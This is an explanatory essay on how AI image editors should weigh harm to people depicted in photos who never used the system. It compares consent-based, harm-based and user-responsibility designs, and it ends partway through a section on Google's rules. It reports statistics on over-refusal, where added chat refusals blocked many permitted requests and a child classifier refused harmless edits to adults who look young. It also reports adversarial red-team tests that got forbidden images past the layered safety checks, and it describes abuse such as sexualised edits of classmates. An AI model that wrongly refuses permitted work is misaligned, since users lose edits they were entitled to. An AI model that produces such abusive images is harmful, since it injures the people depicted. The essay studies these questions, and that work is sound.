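# How image models should weigh harm to people who are depicted but never used the system

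## The person in the picture who is not a user

An AI image editor changes a photograph according to a plain-language instruction, such as "make the sky darker" or "give him a beard". These editors are now built into chatbots and widely used. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 3 billion new images a week across its tools. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give a total of more than 50 billion images for Google's Gemini models by May 2026.

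Many of those images show people. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used automated methods to classify 2.1 million Gemini conversations, without viewing the images, and found that people feature in nearly 80% of the conversations classed as social or viral. In *REALEDIT* (2025), a dataset of edits requested by Reddit users, people are the main subject of about 55% of a sample of 500 input photographs. Neither figure separates users editing pictures of themselves from users editing pictures of someone else, so the share of edits that involve another person is unknown, but even a small share of several billion images a week would involve many people.

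The depicted person is an identifiable real person who appears in the original photograph or the result but is not the one asking for the edit. Their likeness is the set of features by which others recognise them in an image. People disagree about how much weight an image system should give the depicted person's interests when those interests conflict with what the user wants.

### One edit from start to finish

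Suppose an office worker uploads a group photograph and types an instruction to change how one colleague looks in it. The system checks what he has sent, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists a further check on the finished image before he sees it.

If the request passes, the model generates a new picture. In a technique called inpainting, the user marks a region and the model fills it with new content that matches the instruction. Newer editors often don't need the marking, and their makers compete on leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. The colleague's face, the room and the light all carry over from the real photograph, which is a large part of why the result is convincing. In *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, Harrison Dupré (2026) says that fake celebrity photographs on the social network X are convincing because most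 of each picture is genuine.

Then the user keeps the image, sends it to friends or posts it. OpenAI attaches metadata and an invisible watermark that can help a later viewer tell where the picture came from, but neither alerts the colleague. On X, an image can be public as soon as it is made, because Grok, the chatbot built into the site, answers image requests in public replies, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*.

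Four parties have a stake in an edited image. The user asks for the edit. The developer trains the model, runs it and decides what it may produce. The platform is the site or service where the image circulates, and the developer's company sometimes owns it. The depicted person may have posed for a photo but has otherwise played no part.

### Why the usual corrections miss the depicted person

Nearly all the ways that online services find and fix problems depend on the user. Users agree to terms, see warnings, can report bad results and can lose their accounts if they break the rules. The colleague in the party photograph may have no account and has signed nothing. The service doesn't notify her of the edit, and if she never hears of it, she cannot complain.

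In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and repeatedly found harm to children who had not used the system. In one case from 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into sexual images, which then circulated in group chats. The girls had never used the app. Jiao and colleagues conclude that controls on the user cannot address such a case, and observe more generally that a harmed child is often not the party who accepted the terms or who can seek redress.

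Plenty of edits to other people's pictures are harmless, and some are collaborative. For Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor*, a reporter uploaded a picture of a friend's tattooed arm and asked for designs to go around the tattoo. The friend had described what she wanted, looked at four suggestions and asked for changes. But the photograph and a few lines of text were not proof of her consent, because someone who had photographed the same arm on a bus could have sent the same upload.

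Measures of quality also overlook the people depicted. Users who dislike a result discard it and start again, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues could measure how often that happens, but this doesn't capture whether a depicted person would have hated the result. If the office worker gets the picture he wanted, the edit counts as a success, and a refusal counts as a failure. OpenAI promotes its newest editor partly by saying that the subjects of images "look more recognizable", which helps someone restoring a family album but may make matters worse for the colleague.

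Safety tests fill some of the gap. OpenAI runs deliberately difficult requests against its system and reports how many forbidden images get through. But the published results group "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards, in a category called "Other". For the more precise of the two new models, about 1.6% of the test requests in that category ended with a forbidden image being shown. Readers can't work out from that total how many of those images showed a real person in a compromising light.

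The law has begun to give people a way to complain about one class of image that depicts them. Under the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), if someone publishes an intimate image without consent on a platform that mainly hosts its users' content, the platform must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. That person has to discover the image first. The removal duty doesn't cover images that aren't intimate, such as a fake photograph of an arrest, or any image that stays on the user's phone.

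### Photographs, names and who counts as identifiable

A user can get a picture of a real person from an image model by supplying a photograph or typing the person's name. Typing a name works only if training has equipped the model to produce that person's likeness and not just a plausible face, a condition Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) call "indexical sufficiency" in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*. Models have tended to meet this condition for film stars and presidents, because labelled pictures of them are common in the training data. Models don't meet it for most people, but users of open models can change that by training a small extension on photographs of whomever they choose.

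None of this matters when the user supplies a photograph, because the likeness is already in the file. A developer can block famous names or take celebrities' faces out of the training data, but neither step protects a schoolgirl whose classmate has her picture. Users may also come to need a photograph less often. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes image generation that draws on live web searches. If the developer allowed it, a name could in principle be enough to depict anyone with pictures online.

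Bariach and colleagues reviewed a century and a half of court cases on likeness and found no objective test for whether someone is identifiable. It depends on whether viewers recognise the person, even if no face is shown. In one American case they discuss, a man sued over an album cover that showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was out of sight, and the court treated whether he was identifiable as a question for the jury. Similarly, under Congress's 2025 Act, a unique birthmark can be enough. The *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025) from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, goes further. A blurred picture may count, and so may a nude photograph of somebody else with the victim's name attached.

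A person is identifiable if the general public, or only a few acquaintances, could tell who they are from the picture, its caption and its setting, even if the user could not. For example, a photographer may not know a stranger in the background of a beach photograph, but the stranger's sister would recognise her. An image can also involve more people than it seems to. Harrison Dupré traced a fake photograph of the singer Miley Cyrus to a real one of the actress Lena Dunham, whose face had been replaced with Cyrus's. Most viewers would think it showed only Cyrus.

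Recognition is also separate from realism. Everyone can tell whom a good caricature shows, and nobody takes it for a photograph.

### What can go wrong for the depicted person

Bariach and colleagues sort the harms of generated likenesses into seven groups, some of which affect society. Most harms to the depicted person fall into five kinds, and a single picture can cause several of them.

Synthetic intimate imagery causes sexual injury. The term means AI-made sexualised images of a real person, produced or shared without their consent. It is a form of image-based sexual abuse, which also includes real photographs and threats to share them. A woman whose clothes Grok had digitally removed told the BBC she felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype", according to Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026).

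An injury is reputational if the picture lowers the person in other people's eyes. One of the fakes that Harrison Dupré found, for example, shows a heavily pregnant celebrity carrying a bottle of liquor. An injury is deceptive if viewers believe something false about the person, whether or not they think less of that person for it. Another batch of fakes gave a billionaire a hair transplant, which is unlikely to hurt his reputation. A picture can also degrade someone, by making them ridiculous or contemptible, without deceiving anyone.

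The remaining case is a person losing control of their image without suffering further damage. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) compares this to trespass. Someone who walks through your house while you are out wrongs you even if they break nothing and leave no trace, and Kirkpatrick thinks some uses of a person's image are wrong in the same way. One of the main differences between the designs below is whether they treat such uses as wrongs.

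Some real cases are hard to classify by type of harm. Tech Times UK's *I Don't Know Who That Person Is* (2026) reported that Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, discovered that an AI edit had smoothed away the signs of it in a workplace photograph. The edit misrepresented her, and it could also be seen as degrading because it corrected her actual face as if it were a defect. But the picture was not sexual, and it is hard to see how it could have hurt her reputation.

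The harm can also begin at different times. Bariach and colleagues argue that most of these harms begin only when the image reaches other people, because the person who made it knows it is fake. They make exceptions, especially for sexual images of children and some sexual images of adults, which can cause harm just by being made.

### Three designs and six requests

There are three main proposals for how an image system should handle harm to depicted people who never used it. A consent-based design allows an edit only if the depicted person has agreed to it or to edits of that kind. A harm-based design allows an edit unless the result falls in a category the developer considers likely to harm someone. A user-responsibility design allows most edits and holds the user responsible for unlawful use. Developers can combine these designs, for instance by banning all sexual edits of real people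 and leaving users responsible for other edits.

On many requests the three agree, and nobody needs a theory to brighten a landscape. The following six are harder.

1. A user wants to remove a stranger from a holiday photo. This is among the most ordinary things people ask for. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a study of people editing personal photographs, removals of one sort or another made up 21.8% of the edits, and "Remove the people in the background" is the example given. The stranger is identifiable in the original and absent from the result, and the user has no means of asking her.

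2. A user wants to restore a portrait of a dead grandparent, which has faded and torn. The grandparent cannot agree to anything. The model will have to invent whatever the damage has destroyed, perhaps including part of the face.

3. A user wants to put a colleague in a swimsuit. The result contains no nudity, and the colleague may have posted beach photographs of her own. Yet Fontana and colleagues list swimwear among the recurring forms of synthetic intimate imagery that they found on X.

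4. A user wants to take off a woman's headscarf. A filter that looks for bare skin would find only hair. eSafety nevertheless counts a picture as intimate if it shows someone without religious or cultural dress that she consistently wears in public, in circumstances where she could expect privacy. The request is a real one: Tenbarge, in *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*, reported that about 5% of a sample of 500 Grok images added or removed religious or cultural clothing.

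5. A user wants to show a former partner under arrest. Fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest circulated in 2023, but newspapers were there to correct them. A former partner has an employer, a landlord and perhaps a custody hearing, and no press office. The image contains nothing that a filter for sex or violence would catch.

6. A user wants to draw a serving politician as a clown. The drawing is meant to degrade, it fools nobody, and people have mocked their rulers in this way for centuries. Under a strict consent rule the politician could veto it.

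## The consent-based view

People who favour a consent-based design think a person's face belongs to them, as their body or home does. They would have the user ask the person depicted before making an edit, even if it looks harmless to everyone else.

### The case for asking first

Odanga Madung, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, argues for "the right not to be generated". Madung was writing after Grok users had turned photographs of real women and children into sexualised images around the end of 2025. Madung argues that the wrong occurs when a system uses someone's likeness to make an intimate image without their knowledge, before anyone shares it: "The harm is in the processing; distribution simply multiplies the injury." Madung objects to calling this a content moderation problem, because the phrase suggests that the only harm was the spread of a distasteful picture.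 If Madung is right, takedowns cannot be the main remedy, because they come after the wrong has happened. Madung wants developers to ship image systems with "real person edits off by default".

Much of the argument for consent is that the depicted person is often better placed than the user or the developer to judge whether a picture would injure them. That can depend on their faith, their health, their job or a family quarrel, which the others often don't know about. Zenia Stampe, Denmark's culture minister, has described how someone took a picture from her profile and made a video in which she appeared to speak. In B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), she acknowledged that such a clip may carry a satire label or appear on a satire page, but she still found it deeply intrusive to see her own face and body, in a photograph she had taken herself, turned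 into something that was not her. A label might have satisfied a developer concerned only with deception without addressing her objection.

Stampe is the best judge of whether the video hurt her, but that doesn't mean she should have the last word on whether it is allowed. Voters and comedians also have a stake in whether a minister's hurt is a good enough reason to forbid it. The argument for requiring consent is stronger for private people, because the user often has no better reason than amusement to override their objection.

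Defenders of consent also expect any developer's list of harms to have gaps. A nudity filter would miss the headscarf edit, and the smoothing of Rhiannon Morgan's skin would have been even harder to foresee, because retouching software has smoothed skin for decades and few people would think to list that as an injury. A developer who asks the people depicted first doesn't need to foresee such cases, but does have to ask about a great many edits that would bother nobody.

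Performers have a further reason to want a say, because they also earn their living from their faces. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and the talent agency CAA both demand prior consent, and CAA wants artists to be able to set terms, monitor uses and prevent false endorsements. A contract and a fee may satisfy a performer, but someone who values control of their face for the sake of dignity may not want a market in faces at all. This difference has already caused problems for people drafting laws.

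### Portrait law in Germany and Denmark

German law has started from consent for more than a century. In 1898 two photographers broke into the room where Otto von Bismarck had just died and took pictures of the body. The lack of a clear rule against publishing them helped bring about the Art Copyright Act of 1907. Section 22 forbids distributing or publicly displaying a portrait without the consent of the person it shows. A portrait here means any recognisable picture of someone, so a drawing or an altered photograph can count. If the person was paid to pose, the law presumes consent in case of doubt. For ten years after the person's death, consent must come from the surviving spouse or partner and the children, or from the parents if there are none.

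Section 23 then lists four kinds of picture that people may publish without consent:

- portraits from the sphere of contemporary history, which in practice means pictures that inform the public about matters of general interest;
- pictures in which people appear only as an incidental part of a landscape or other place;
- pictures of meetings, processions and similar events in which the people shown took part;
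- portraits that nobody commissioned, if publishing them serves a higher interest of art.

Under a closing paragraph, none of the four applies if publication would harm a legitimate interest of the person shown or, if that person has died, of their relatives.

Denmark has drafted a consent rule for digital imitations of people. Nine parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, and the government then sent its *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* to the European Union. Section 73a would require a person's consent before anyone could make available to the public a realistic, digitally generated imitation of their physical characteristics, such as their appearance or voice. The protection would cover foreigners as well as Danes and would last until 50 years after the person's death. The section exempts caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of power or society, unless the imitation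 is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. It also carries over two of the Copyright Act's exceptions for reporting current events.

Denmark missed the draft's starting date of 1 July 2026. Stampe introduced a bill on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the new year. According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), the bill keeps the exemption for satire and criticism and that exemption's limit for dangerous misinformation. The bill still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). Parliament had apparently not passed it by early December. Cyprus's parliament had already created a comparable right in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

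The Danish draft does not make violating section 73a a punishable offence under the Copyright Act. Its main purpose is to make such imitations illegal content, so that European rules oblige platforms to remove them. But the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) points out that large platforms would only have to block the content inside Denmark, so viewers elsewhere could still see it.

Some scholars who share the aim object to the method. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights*, call the Danish proposal fundamentally flawed in its concept and purpose. Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright scholar, explains a main part of the problem in a Wolters Kluwer blog post about the Danish plan and a similar Dutch one. Copyright exists to create markets in which people buy and sell permission to use things, so a right modelled on it treats a likeness as something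 to license. That suits CAA's clients, who already sell theirs, much better than it suits a schoolgirl who needs her classmates to leave her picture alone. The objection is to the legal form and does not undermine the demand for consent.

Both countries' portrait rules apply when someone publishes a picture. An image model has to accept or refuse a request before anyone knows whether the user will post the result or keep it private. A consent-based design is therefore stricter than the laws that seem to support it, unless the developer permits private edits and relies on the user to ask the person depicted before posting. Danish criminal law comes closer to Madung's position in one area, since it already punishes people who, without justification, produce sexual material that manipulates someone else's appearance, whether or not they share it.

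### Three ways to record consent

A developer who adopts a consent rule has to decide what counts as consent. Under opt-in, the depicted person must agree before anyone edits their picture. Under opt-out, users may edit the picture until the depicted person objects. Under attestation, the user declares that the depicted person has agreed, and the depicted person may never learn of the declaration.

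Photographers have long obtained opt-in consent through a signed form called a model release. Stock libraries, which license ready-made pictures to advertisers and publishers, require a release from each recognisable person in a picture offered for commercial use. A parent or guardian signs for a child. Without a release, the library can usually still offer the picture for editorial use, such as illustrating a news story. Standard releases typically allow later buyers to crop, alter and combine the pictures for almost any purpose other than pornography or defamation, and the person depicted cannot withdraw permission. Courts have had to decide what a signed release covers. Releases work well in a trade where the people photographed are few, known and often paid, but asking someone to get them from all forty guests in a wedding photograph would be a heavy demand.

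OpenAI built a much more flexible opt-in for Sora, an app for making short AI videos that it launched in September 2025. A person who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip of their face and voice in the app. The clip gave the model their likeness and gave OpenAI some evidence that the person enrolling was the person shown. OpenAI first called the result a cameo and later a character. Its owner could keep it to themselves or share it with people they approved, mutual followers, or everyone.

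OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes the controls that owners had over their characters. They could withdraw access at any time, and they could see, delete or report any video that included their character, even other users' drafts. This addressed the usual problem that the depicted person never hears of the edit. Owners could also switch on stricter limits, for example against major changes to their appearance or embarrassing situations. OpenAI set the options, but the depicted person chose among them, so two people with different sensitivities could get different rules. Someone who signs a single, irrevocable release has none of these controls.

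These controls worked only for people who had enrolled, and most people in an ordinary user's photographs had not. In the same post, from March 2026, OpenAI said it would let users make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented. It placed stricter limits on the content of these videos than on videos with characters, and even stricter limits if the photograph showed a child or someone who looked young. OpenAI thus compensated for weaker evidence of consent with stricter rules about harm. The post describes no way for someone in an uploaded photograph to see drafts or withdraw permission.

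Attestation reminds users that they need permission and makes it harder for a user who lied to plead ignorance later. But honest and dishonest users tick the same box, and whether a system can tell them apart is a separate problem. Attestation also moves a consent-based design somewhat closer to user responsibility, because it relies on the user's word.

Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice on the post, so the closure is poor evidence about whether the consent controls worked.

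### Muse Image, 7 to 10 July 2026

Meta tried an opt-out approach on a much larger population. On 7 July 2026 it launched Muse Image, the first image model from its Superintelligence Labs, inside the Meta AI chatbot. Users could name a public Instagram account in a request, and the model could then use that account's photographs to put the person into a new picture. CyberInsider quotes Meta describing the feature as a way to "bring specific Instagram profiles right into your images".

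Meta excluded private accounts and users under 18, as The Next Web's *Meta killed its Muse Image AI feature three days after launch* reported. It included every other account unless the holder opted out by opening a menu called "Sharing and reuse" and turning off reuse for both posts and short videos. Engadget's *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt* noted that these controls already governed how other people could reuse photos on Instagram. So a person who had never opened the menu, or who had left reuse on for an unrelated reason, counted as willing to appear in AI images. Meta also did not notify people when someone used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*.

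The reaction was quick. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, objected that people should not wake up to find "their face has become raw material for someone else's AI experiment". Tubefilter (2026) reported that Privacy International, a British campaign group, made much the same complaint to the BBC. CAA called on Meta to "make protection the default on Muse Image, not the exception". The actor Hannah Einbinder told her Instagram followers to switch the feature off. On Thursday SAG-AFTRA gave its members and all other Instagram users the same advice, and said that anything other than "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" was unacceptable.

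Meta first defended the tool on grounds of harm, telling Axios that it had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, also publicly cited the safety measures. Less than a day later, on Friday 10 July, Meta added a note to its *Introducing Muse Image* (2026). It said that it had meant to give people control over whether others could reference their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. SAG-AFTRA called the withdrawal "the responsible thing to do", according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

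The episode comes close to separating the consent-based view from the harm-based one, because critics objected even though Meta already had a list of forbidden harms. But harm was also a concern. SAG-AFTRA spoke of "obvious dangers and harms" as well as consent, and CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a comment from a law firm, lists impersonation and scams among the concerns. Some critics may also have doubted that Meta's filters would work. Still, they asked for a different default, which better filters alone would not have provided.

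It is less clear what ordinary Instagram users wanted. The loudest objections came from performers, their representatives and privacy campaigners. The feature lasted three days, and Meta gave no figures in its announcement for how many people opted out or how many pictures users made. Meta's retreat under pressure shows that it found the default hard to defend in public, but most people might still have agreed if Meta had asked them.

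An opt-out protects only people who know about the feature, and Meta neither asked account holders beforehand nor told them afterwards. The setting also belonged to an account, so someone without one who appeared in a friend's public photographs could not opt out. CMS adds that it was unclear whether pictures made before someone opted out would remain. The owner of a Sora character could at least have found and deleted such pictures.

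Muse Image itself is still available, and in its post Meta still suggests using it to erase a "photobomber" or to combine several photographs into one. The post does not describe any step for getting consent from the people in an uploaded photograph. A user who saves a stranger's public picture and uploads it may therefore be able to do much of what the tagging feature did, with slightly more effort.

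### The six requests under a strict rule

Under a strict consent rule, a system would refuse all six requests in the previous section unless the depicted person had agreed. This seems right for three of them: the colleague in a swimsuit, the removed headscarf, and the fake arrest. The colleague has not agreed to the swimsuit picture, even if she chose to post beach photographs. The developer can refuse these requests without deciding whether swimwear is sexual or learning which religious garments matter to whom.

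A consent rule can also allow more than a list of forbidden harms. If a swimwear company has a suitable release from the person in the photo, a consent-based system could make a swimsuit edit that a system banning all such edits would refuse. The same is true if a colleague wants a swimsuit picture of herself for a joke and asks a friend to make it.

The strict rule works badly for the holiday photograph. The user cannot find the stranger to ask for her consent, so she stays in the picture, where she presumably has less privacy than if the user had removed her. A developer could fix this by requiring consent only from people who are still identifiable in the edited image. But removal can also wrong someone, as when a company erases one engineer from a photograph of its prize-winning team and so misrepresents who did the work.

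A dead grandparent can never agree, so the strict rule would forbid the restoration. Defenders usually let relatives decide, but this can be awkward in practice. German law, for example, doesn't include grandchildren among the relatives who decide. If the grandfather died six years ago, his grandson would need the agreement of the widow and the grandfather's children before posting the restored portrait. Four years later, he would need nobody's agreement. The Danish draft protects the dead for 50 years, but section 73a itself doesn't name who may consent for them. Neither rule covers a restoration made for the living-room wall, because it isn't published.

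Under a strict consent rule, a politician could block any unflattering picture of themselves, including a drawing of them as a clown. The rule would therefore give the most power to the people whom others have the best reasons to mock.

### Exceptions, and the return of a harm test

Few defenders of consent would accept these results. Madung writes that the right not to be generated is "not a veto on all synthetic media", and exempts fictional characters, generic figures and writing about public figures. The German and Danish exceptions are broader and cover most of the difficult cases.

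Germany's exception for people who are incidental to a scene would let a user publish a holiday photograph that happens to include a stranger. A developer could apply the same idea to an image model and allow edits to the light, the sky or anything else except her. The exception would stop applying if the user cropped the picture around her and changed her clothes, because she would then be its subject.

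Children need someone, normally a parent, to decide for them. This works for a photograph of a school play. It gives little protection when the parent is making the embarrassing picture, and none when the user is a classmate who falsely ticks a box to confirm consent, as the boys in a case like Almendralejo could have done. Sexual images of children are banned because of the harm to the child, whoever agrees to them, so no parent may authorise one.

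Satire and journalism have the widest exceptions. The Danish draft would allow the clown drawing as caricature, and in any case the draft covers only realistic imitations. German law would treat the drawing as a picture from contemporary history or as art. A newspaper that reprints a fake arrest photograph to expose it could rely on the provisions for news.

Such broad permissions need limits, and those limits depend on harm. Germany withdraws all four of its exceptions when publication would injure a legitimate interest of the depicted person. Denmark withdraws its satire exception when the picture is seriously dangerous misinformation, and the notes to its draft list life, health, private life, reputation and property among the interests at stake. Even the model release, which seems to rest on consent alone, usually excludes pornography and defamation.

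These limits are hard to apply. The Danish think tank Justitia warned that the misinformation clause could leave satirists unsure of what they may do, because Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation". A member of parliament put the point to the minister in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*. Stampe concedes that the line will be difficult to draw and would leave it to the courts. An image model has a few seconds and only the user's input, while a court can take months over one picture and hear from both sides. To apply the Danish exception, the model's developer would have to build classifiers for satire and for serious harm, and a harm-based design needs much the same tools.

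The exceptions do bring back a harm test, and that test decides most cases involving politicians and other people in the news. For private people the default still matters, because a consent-based system refuses an edit that fits no category anyone has thought of, while a harm-based system allows it. Madung's own proposal can be read either way. "Off by default" would cover every edit of a real person, but the next sentence mentions only edits for "sexual, fraudulent, or impersonation purposes". On that narrower reading, the proposal is a list of harms and would allow the smoothing of Morgan's skin.

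A workable consent rule would probably also need an exception for trivial edits, because it would be impractical to ask everyone in a wedding photograph before correcting its colours. Someone would have to decide which edits are trivial. Brightening and cropping would surely qualify, and many people would add removing blemishes, which is close to what the edit did to Morgan.

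## The harm-based view

A system with a harm-based design refuses only the kinds of picture likely to harm someone. Supporters of this design think everyone has a right not to be harmed by a picture, but not a right to be asked about each picture of them.

### The case for aiming at injury

Most edits to pictures of other people are probably harmless or kind. A user might brighten a friend's face, or add a brother who missed the family gathering. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported that the company's output in November was 4 billion images a week. If one in a hundred of those showed somebody other than the user, a strict consent rule would require at least 40 million permissions a week. Many users would give up on the edit, and others would falsely claim to have permission.

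Asking for permission can also be worse for the depicted person than the edit. A user who wanted permission from a stranger in the background of a beach photo would first have to find out who she was, which intrudes on her more than erasing her from the photo does.

People can also be harmed by pictures they agreed to. Someone may consent to a degrading picture because a controlling partner insists, and a harm rule would still forbid it. A harm rule also works when the user lies about consent. OpenAI relied on this in Sora, where it set stricter content limits for photographs when it had only the user's word that the people in them had agreed.

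Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, defended this approach in March 2025, when the company added image generation to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025), the essay that accompanied the launch, describes a move away from blanket refusals towards "a more precise approach focused on preventing real-world harm". Jang argues that staff at an AI company can't foresee what people will want to make and shouldn't be the arbiters of it. Jang also objects to asking whether better memes are worth having if somebody could use them to hurt people, because the question requires small everyday pleasures to be justified against a hypothetical worst case. The losses from refusing are also easy to miss, since nobody sees the pictures that users never got to make.

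This argument is persuasive for pictures of dragons or of the user's own face, but it is weaker when the user enjoys the picture and someone else bears the risk. Jang mentions the interests of the person depicted only when discussing public figures, who are the people best able to respond.

### The opt-out for public figures

OpenAI had tried to stop its earlier image generators, the DALL·E series, from producing any picture of a public figure. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for GPT-4o's image generator, describes a narrower rule. Users could ask for an adult public figure by name, and the system would apply the same restrictions it applied to uploaded photographs of anyone, including limits on erotic, violent and hateful images. OpenAI expected the change to help with education, history, satire and political speech. Public figures could opt out of being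 depicted.

Jang presents the opt-out as a way to avoid deciding who is "important enough" for special treatment. Anyone the models could depict would decide for themselves whether to opt out. This adds an element of consent to a harm-based design. Like Meta's default for Instagram accounts, it has the weakness of protecting only people who know about it.

The opt-out also does little for people who aren't famous. A reader commenting on the essay asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. Blocking a name doesn't stop someone from using an uploaded photograph, so to protect such people the system would have to compare uploaded faces with those on the list. OpenAI doesn't mention the opt-out in its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, the versions it released in April and September 2026.

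Some of the press was sceptical. BGR objected that OpenAI was letting ChatGPT make deepfakes "with such ease". The Decoder pointed out that competitors such as xAI, which develops Grok, imposed fewer restrictions and might have been pressuring OpenAI to keep pace. A commercial motive doesn't make Jang's argument wrong, but it matters because a harm rule lets the developer decide what counts as harm, and a developer that loses customers by being strict has a reason to be lenient.

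### One request through four checks

Suppose a user uploads a portrait of a former partner and asks for a picture of him in handcuffs between two police officers. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 describes checks at four points.

1. Before the request reaches the image generator, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policy and refuses it if it breaks the rules.
2. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, inspects the photograph and the text, and can block either.
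3. The system analyses the photograph and the instruction together to detect malicious edits. The portrait is innocent, and adding handcuffs would be innocent in a photograph of a magician's table, but in combination they make a false picture of a man under arrest.
4. The safety reasoning model inspects the finished picture before the user sees it.

The last check matters even if the user meant well. Bariach and colleagues describe a tendency called "inappropriate degradation", in which a harmless request produces an offensive picture because the model learned from material scraped from the internet.

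OpenAI reached this arrangement in stages. In March 2025 the chat model made the first refusals, classifiers then screened the request and any uploaded image, and a reasoning model helped screen the output. By April 2026 separate safety classifiers made the first refusals, and the reasoning model checked inputs as well as outputs. In September a language model took over the first step. OpenAI also listed the joint analysis for the first time and said the reasoning model was trained to consider the user's intent. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November and lists a separate system card for it on its *Deployment safety* page.

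Checking both requests and finished pictures catches violations that either check alone would miss. For Images 2.0, OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from requests written to produce forbidden results, and an automated grader judged that 685 broke the policy. The picture check caught 598 of these. The request check caught 529, including 60 that the picture check missed. Both checks missed the remaining 27, or 3.9%. In a slower "thinking" mode, 6.7% of the model's pictures were forbidden, compared with 22% before, because OpenAI had trained it to turn bad requests into safe pictures, but the two checks together missed 12.5% of the forbidden ones.

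### What stricter checks cost

A system that refuses every request produces no forbidden pictures, so a test of a harm rule also has to count over-refusals, which are refusals of requests that the system's own policy allows. In 2025 OpenAI measured both kinds of error on three sets of requests, first with the classifiers and output checks alone, then with refusals by the chat model added.

| Test requests | Forbidden output, before and after adding chat refusals | Over-refusal, before and after |
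|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers trying to defeat the safeguards | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Generated automatically to probe each policy | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Text prompts modelled on real use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

On the human testers' requests, the extra layer removed about a third of the forbidden output and more than doubled the wrongful refusals. If both rates are shares of the same conversations, the system refused about five acceptable requests for every forbidden picture it stopped. That may be worthwhile if the picture would have humiliated someone and each refusal delayed a user by a minute. On prompts resembling ordinary use, the chat refusals changed very little in either direction. Those prompts were all text, however, so the result is weak evidence about edits to uploaded photographs.

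The extra layer of chat refusals added between three and four percentage points of over-refusal for each point of forbidden output it removed, both for erotic content and for violent, abusive or hateful images. For erotic content, it cut forbidden output on the human testers' requests from 2.9% to 2.1% and raised over-refusal from 8.8% to 11.6%. For violent, abusive or hateful images, forbidden output fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, while over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. With the chat refusals in place, both errors were roughly twice as common in the second group as in the first. This fits the idea that nudity is easier to recognise than cruelty, although the second group includes much besides bullying, such as extremist propaganda and gore.

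People can get angry when a model wrongly refuses their requests. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum about the company's image model of that name, one user complained that the safety filter had rejected a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Another called the model unusable for swimwear and lingerie advertising.

The 2026 results look better but are harder to interpret. In OpenAI's tests, 2.07% of requests for sexual material ended with a forbidden picture on the user's screen with Images 2.0, compared with 0.52% with the more precise version of Images 2.5. OpenAI doesn't call the difference statistically significant. The percentages would fit a test of 193 requests in which the number of forbidden pictures fell from four to one, which could easily be chance. About 89% of the requests ended in a block and most of the rest in a harmless picture.

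OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't give an over-refusal rate, so readers can't tell whether the newer system got better at separating good requests from bad ones or refused more.

### Photographs of children

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation, it initially banned all edits to realistic uploaded images of children rather than judging the harm of each edit. A parent couldn't even use it to brighten a school portrait. Jang says the company chose to "play it safe" whenever a decision involved young people.

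To enforce the ban, OpenAI built a classifier that sorted each upload into one of three classes: no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. A picture with both an adult and a child counted as a child. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the 1,113 realistic children, missing about 33. But only 80% of the images it labelled as children belonged in that class, and around 270 were false alarms. It correctly labelled 78% of the realistic adults.

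OpenAI had tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, so adults who look young would be refused harmless edits more often than other adults. Children appeared in over a quarter of the test images. If they appear in a smaller share of the pictures people upload, false alarms might make up more than a fifth of the "child" labels in everyday use, because the same rate of mistakes about adults would produce more false alarms for each child found. When the classifier missed a child, the ban failed, but the separate checks for sexual material still applied.

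OpenAI said it would consider whether it could safely allow such edits later. Its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 mention extra tests for risks to minors but not the ban.

### Google's rules

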